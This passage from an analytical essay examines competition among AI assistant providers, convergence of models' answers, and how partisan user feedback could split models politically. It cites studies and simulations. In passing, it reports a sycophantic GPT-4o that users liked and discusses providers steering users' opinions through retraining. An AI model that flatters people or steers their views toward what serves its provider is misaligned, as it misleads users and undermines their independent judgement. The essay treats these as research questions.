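With ten firms, one firm's exaggerated forecast moves the programmers only a tenth as far as a monopoly's would, so each firm gains less by exaggerating. As the number of firms grows, the forecast approaches the performatively stable point of 75 percent, which a single firm would also reach by plain retraining. If the firms collude, perhaps because the same large investors own them all, their powers add up to a monopoly's and the forecast returns to 83 percent.

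In this model, competition removes the reward for steering people, but retraining still influences them. Even with very many firms, the share of programmers who prefer brevity rises from 70 to 75 percent.

### How well do assistants fit the assumptions?

Assistants are not perfect substitutes, and people don't switch as readily as the two-firm theorem requires. Törnberg and colleagues draw on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use, with payment for accuracy. Of these participants, 71 percent returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice. Their estimates imply a return rate of about 65 percent when the systems had neutral labels and 77 percent when participants saw the brand names. Some of this loyalty is surely a sensible preference for the better model. But the participants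 had no subscription or saved conversations to lose, so real users probably switch even less.

Stored memory means that users lose more by leaving as time goes on. Suppose an assistant's knowledge of a woman's projects and habits is worth $15 a month to her, and a rival is otherwise identical. Her surplus from staying is then $15 a month, which limits how far she would adapt to the company's demands. If she could take the memory to the rival, the surplus would fall to zero. A rule that made memories portable might therefore limit a provider's power more than the arrival of another provider would.

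The market is also far from evenly split among many firms, though how far depends on the measure. ChatGPT's market share fell below 50 percent for the first time in 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower of 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude. These shares match the user numbers it lists. ChatGPT's share of sessions is higher, at more than 81 percent of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

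The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, sums the squares of firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. It is roughly 3,000 when calculated from the user figures and above 6,500 when calculated from the session figures. The estimates come from different firms and months, but most of the gap probably reflects how often people open each app. Session figures seem more useful for questions about steering, since a company has little influence over somebody who never opens its assistant.

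Even in a market of equal firms, a company would lose users only over changes that they notice and dislike. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. If people reward flattery, companies competing for them have a reason to supply more of it.

### Do rival models give the same answers?

Switching providers protects a user less if the rival's model gives similar answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than twenty laboratories 96 simple requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times per model. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers about trees. When the models could pick any word, 46 percent of their answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of responses.

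People also name oaks, so Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with older surveys of people. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' replies, against 36 percent of people's first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered American students around 2004 and asked for lists of examples, but differences in procedure alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

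Models that avoid the most popular answer mostly agree on the second choice as well. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent were mustard. Asking for something unusual only partly reduces this agreement. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 percent of the answers were "durian". Someone who consults three assistants may therefore get closer to one opinion than three.

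We can learn little about advice or argument from one-word answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied longer replies to open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, replies from different models to the same request had averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models shared whole phrases in a product description for iPhone cases. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the replies appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

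Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the similarity exists but argue that Jiang and colleagues' comparison exaggerated it. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible replies to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These replies had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

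| Pairs of replies | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Same request, any two replies (Jiang and colleagues) | 61% |
| Same request, different ideas, grouped by computed similarity | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas, grouped by a language model | 20% |

Pairs of replies to the same request still pass the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence survives the stricter test. But the replies do not split into two groups of metaphors. In the data that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90 percent used the river, only 3 percent used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. This correction hardly makes the models look more varied.

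Neither paper has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges in a revised version that replies to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any verdict of this kind depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. The census is stronger evidence because it matches words exactly and has a human comparison, though its questions are trivial.

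Two other papers report similar results on less trivial tasks. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds that models agree with one another more than human readers do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had models play games in which they scored by giving the same answer as their partner. Different models matched 53 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people.

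### A common push without collusion

Suppose four providers each have a quarter of the users, and each can move its own users' opinions by 10 points. If each provider chooses its direction by coin toss, the pushes partly cancel and the population's mean opinion shifts by 3.75 points on average. If all four push the same way, it shifts by 10 points. Each provider's $P$ for the whole population is 2.5 points in both cases, so a regulator who examined the providers one at a time would miss the difference.

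Competing providers push users in similar directions if they collect similar feedback. If two providers each collect a million ratings from the same kind of people, both pools mainly reflect what those people have in common. The two reward models then favour much the same answers, including the compromises that Borda count favours. Because this requires no communication between the providers, a competition authority would find no agreement to prosecute.

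This could happen, but the best evidence on where convergence arises points to an earlier stage of training. Parikh tested open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the other models' favourite developed as follows:

| Stage | Share matching the common favourite |
|---|---|
| After training on general text | 23% |
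| After imitating ideal responses | 54% |
| After training on preferences | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% |

Most of the change came when the model learned to imitate examples, before it was trained on preferences. Even at that stage, training mainly strengthened answers that the original model already ranked highly. Commercial developers may rely more on user feedback, so the result doesn't rule out pooling as a cause, but pooling is unlikely to be the main reason for so many oaks.

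Shared data is a more plausible explanation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping sources or train on text that other companies' models wrote. Parikh found possible evidence of the second. OLMo never picked "serendipity" before it was trained on examples, but picked it 14 percent of the time afterwards. Those examples included records of an artificial random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. He calls this a correlation, and the word was rare in the data overall.

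If retraining on similar feedback were steadily making providers' models more alike, newer models should also be more conventional than older ones. Successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen did become more conventional in the census, but Claude's latest generation partly reversed its earlier trend. Across the major providers, no clear trend remains once Parikh compares models of similar size.

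Feedback could matter more for tone and judgement, which one-word answers don't reveal. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that reward models tracked the average rating less well when people disagreed or when the replies were about equally good. If a reward model prefers one of two equally good replies, training on it tends to make the assistant stop giving the other. If several companies' reward models shared the same arbitrary preference, their assistants would converge even where users' tastes differ most. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether reward models share such preferences.

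### When separate audiences train separate models

The argument from similar feedback fails if providers attract different kinds of people. In the experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. Törnberg and colleagues asked how audiences divided in this way would affect the models they train.

The researchers trained two copies of a small open model on the same 500 survey questions. One copy received synthetic feedback from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other received the reverse. For each question, the model wrote eight candidate answers. A synthetic user preferred the answer with the most support in her party and rejected the one with the least. Training made preferred answers more likely. They tested both copies on 160 questions that neither had seen, chosen because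 the parties differ widely on them.

| Model | Unseen questions on which the copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five training runs. In every run with every model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular among Democrats than the other copy's answers. This consistency is better evidence than the percentages, because two copies can drift apart by chance. The main experiment had no pairs trained on the same mixture of users for comparison.

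When the researchers removed a whole policy area from Qwen's training feedback, the copies still differed on about 40 percent of the questions in that area, and most of the partisan direction remained. A company that filters one political subject out of its feedback might therefore still change the model's answers on that subject. Mistral and GPT-OSS showed this effect much less consistently.

The experiment was a stress test, and its feedback was far more partisan than a real audience's. If 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a policy, support in a real pool that is 90 percent Democratic would be 58 percent. In the experiment it would be 90 percent, because every synthetic Democrat votes for her party's favourite. Real audiences also seem much less sorted by party. The largest gap between the parties' choices in the human experiment was 19.9 points. In a market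 with two assistants, that gap would give audiences split about 60 to 40 between the parties, and support for the policy would be 52 percent in one pool and 48 percent in the other.

A difference of 4 points can matter because training can turn a narrow majority into near-certain output. If support for a policy is just above 50 percent in one provider's pool and just below it in another's, the two models could give opposite answers almost every time. This could happen only on questions where the country is close to evenly divided, since a policy with 70 percent support overall would win in both pools. Training with fewer passes over the data and smaller steps also greatly reduced the effect. The Qwen copies then differed on only 3.1 percent of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8 percent.

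Pooling the feedback also worked in a separate test with an even smaller Qwen model, where the researchers replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole population.

| Feedback from the whole population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

Half-pooling roughly halved the divergence. In the last row, the two copies learned from separate random samples of the same population, so the 3.8 percent is a rough estimate of how much divergence chance produces, which the main experiment lacked. But each row comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could easily change on repetition.

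### When would the split feed itself?

If users then chose assistants for their politics, a small difference between models could grow. The more conservative model would attract conservatives, train on their feedback and become more conservative still. Törnberg and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 to 1. Users cluster around −0.4 and 0.4 and never change their views, and the models start close to 0. In each round, every user picks a model, preferring one near her own position. Each model then moves part of the way towards its audience's average feedback, while regularization pulls it back towards 0.

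A simplified calculation shows when differences grow. Let $\alpha$ be how strongly users care about political fit, $\eta$ how far a model moves towards its audience in a round, and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull towards 0. If half of users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4, a model slightly to the right of its rivals, by a distance $d$, attracts an audience whose average is about $0.4\,\alpha d$ to the right. After one round, therefore,

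$$d_{\text{next}}\approx\big[1+\eta\,(0.4\,\alpha-1)-\lambda\big]\,d .$$

| Setting ($\eta=0.05$) | Change in $d$ per round |
|---|---|
| $\alpha=4$, $\lambda=0.01$ (the simulation's standard case) | +2% |
| Users care half as much ($\alpha=2$) | −2% |
| Stronger pull towards 0 ($\lambda=0.05$) | −2% |
| All models learn from the same pooled feedback | −6% |

The full simulation behaves in much the same way. In the standard case the models separate, and their starting order almost always determines their final order. Pooling feedback removes most of the separation, and so does randomly shuffling feedback between models while users keep choosing as before. If users habitually return to the same model, the separation grows, so this loyalty helps divide the market as well as weakening competition.

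The standard case is close to the one that most favours a split. The human experiment is consistent with values of $\alpha$ from about 1 to 4, depending on how different the models seemed to participants, and only the top of that range produces growth in the simplified formula. Törnberg and colleagues likewise find plausible cases on both sides of the boundary and don't predict that the market will fragment.

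They also point out that people choose among existing assistants along party lines, but nobody has tested whether people would notice and follow the particular differences that partisan feedback creates. They propose a blind test in which people choose between the two trained copies.

Some evidence suggests that brand matters more than behaviour. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports a survey in which Americans judged Grok's answers to be the most left-wing among the major models released by late summer 2025, even though it is Republicans who favour Grok. *@Grok Is This True?* describes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew which model had written them. Perplexity's fact-checks produced no such division.

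If people choose a model by brand alone, the models still move apart but soon stop, because changes in their answers no longer change who uses them. With audiences fixed at 60 to 40, the standard settings would leave two models about 0.07 on either side of the centre. The split reinforces itself only if the models' answers affect which one people use, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which users preferred chatbots whose answers matched their politics, even though these chatbots left them less informed. The survey that covered Grok, however, found little desire for echo chambers in either party.

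The mainstream assistants haven't visibly split so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that most had not changed much in response to political shifts in Washington, with Grok as the exception. Openly partisan chatbots have appeared on conservative social media sites, but their makers built them to be partisan, so they aren't evidence of a feedback loop.

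### One shared target or several?

Pooling feedback across groups keeps rival models similar by giving them the same target, and homogenization requires a single target. Suppose four people rate their support for rent control at 10, 30, 70 and 90, and each moves halfway towards the position of the assistant she uses. If they all share one assistant trained on their four views, it settles at 50. If each pair instead uses an assistant trained only on its own views, the first pair's assistant settles at 20 and the second pair's at 80.

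| | Before | One shared assistant | Two separate assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 10, 30, 70, 90 | 30, 40, 60, 70 | 15, 25, 75, 85 |
| Gap within each pair | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap between the pairs' averages | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Variance | 1,000 | 250 | 925 |

The shared assistant removes three quarters of the variance in opinion. Separate assistants preserve nearly all of it, but people within each camp become as alike as they would with a shared assistant, while the camps stay as far apart as before. A researcher who measured only the overall spread of opinion would conclude that little had changed. Separate models therefore protect, at best, the variety between groups, and dissenters within each group are worse off under either arrangement.

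The case for a shared target is strongest for questions that have a right answer. If Democrats' and Republicans' assistants gave different figures for crime or vaccine safety, the two parties would lose a common basis for argument. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, warns that people might seek AI systems that confirm what they already believe, and prefers systems that are accurate and neutral between lawful values.

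However, a shared target spreads its mistakes to everyone, and somebody has to decide what it contains. Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling changes the political question from which model people use to whose preferences define the shared one. If the people who click most define it, the largest or most active group gets its way without anyone having chosen that outcome. People who dislike the result then have no other model to switch to, so they lose the protection that competition was supposed to offer.

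Providers could take several middle courses. One with an audience of 60 percent Democrats and 40 percent Republicans could balance its sample by weighting each Democrat's rating by 0.83 and each Republican's by 1.25. It would need to know or guess users' politics, which is hard to reconcile with removing identities from the data. Providers could also test each new version before release against feedback from audiences with different mixes of users, and look for answers that depend on who supplied the ratings.

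Balancing feedback within one company does less if each company attracts different users. In that case, Törnberg and colleagues suggest that companies share reference datasets and evaluation standards and undergo independent audits. Companies wouldn't have to exchange raw user data. The pooling test suggests that sharing a modest portion of feedback could help, since replacing a quarter of the feedback cut divergence by a third. Most of each model's feedback could still reflect its own users.

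A company could also offer several openly different models or personalities and let people choose. This suits tone and style, because a user who likes blunt answers harms nobody by getting them. It is riskier for politics, because each variant would attract its own audience and could repeat the same split inside one company, unless the company trained the variants' factual answers on common feedback. One model that adapts to each user would avoid visible fragmentation, but it can give the two parties different answers in private, as the test with party labels showed.

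It seems most reasonable to pool feedback about facts and keep feedback about taste separate. Contested values fit neither category, and whether to use one model or several for them is a political choice.

Shared reference data could also have some of the effects of collusion. In the theory, firms that act as one regain a monopoly's power, and companies that train towards a common dataset partly act as one. The risk is smaller if the data come from people whom the models haven't influenced, because the companies then can't use the dataset to reward their own steering. But whoever selects those people would influence every major assistant at once, which no single provider can do now. The selection should be public and open to challenge, and it shouldn't be left to the companies alone.
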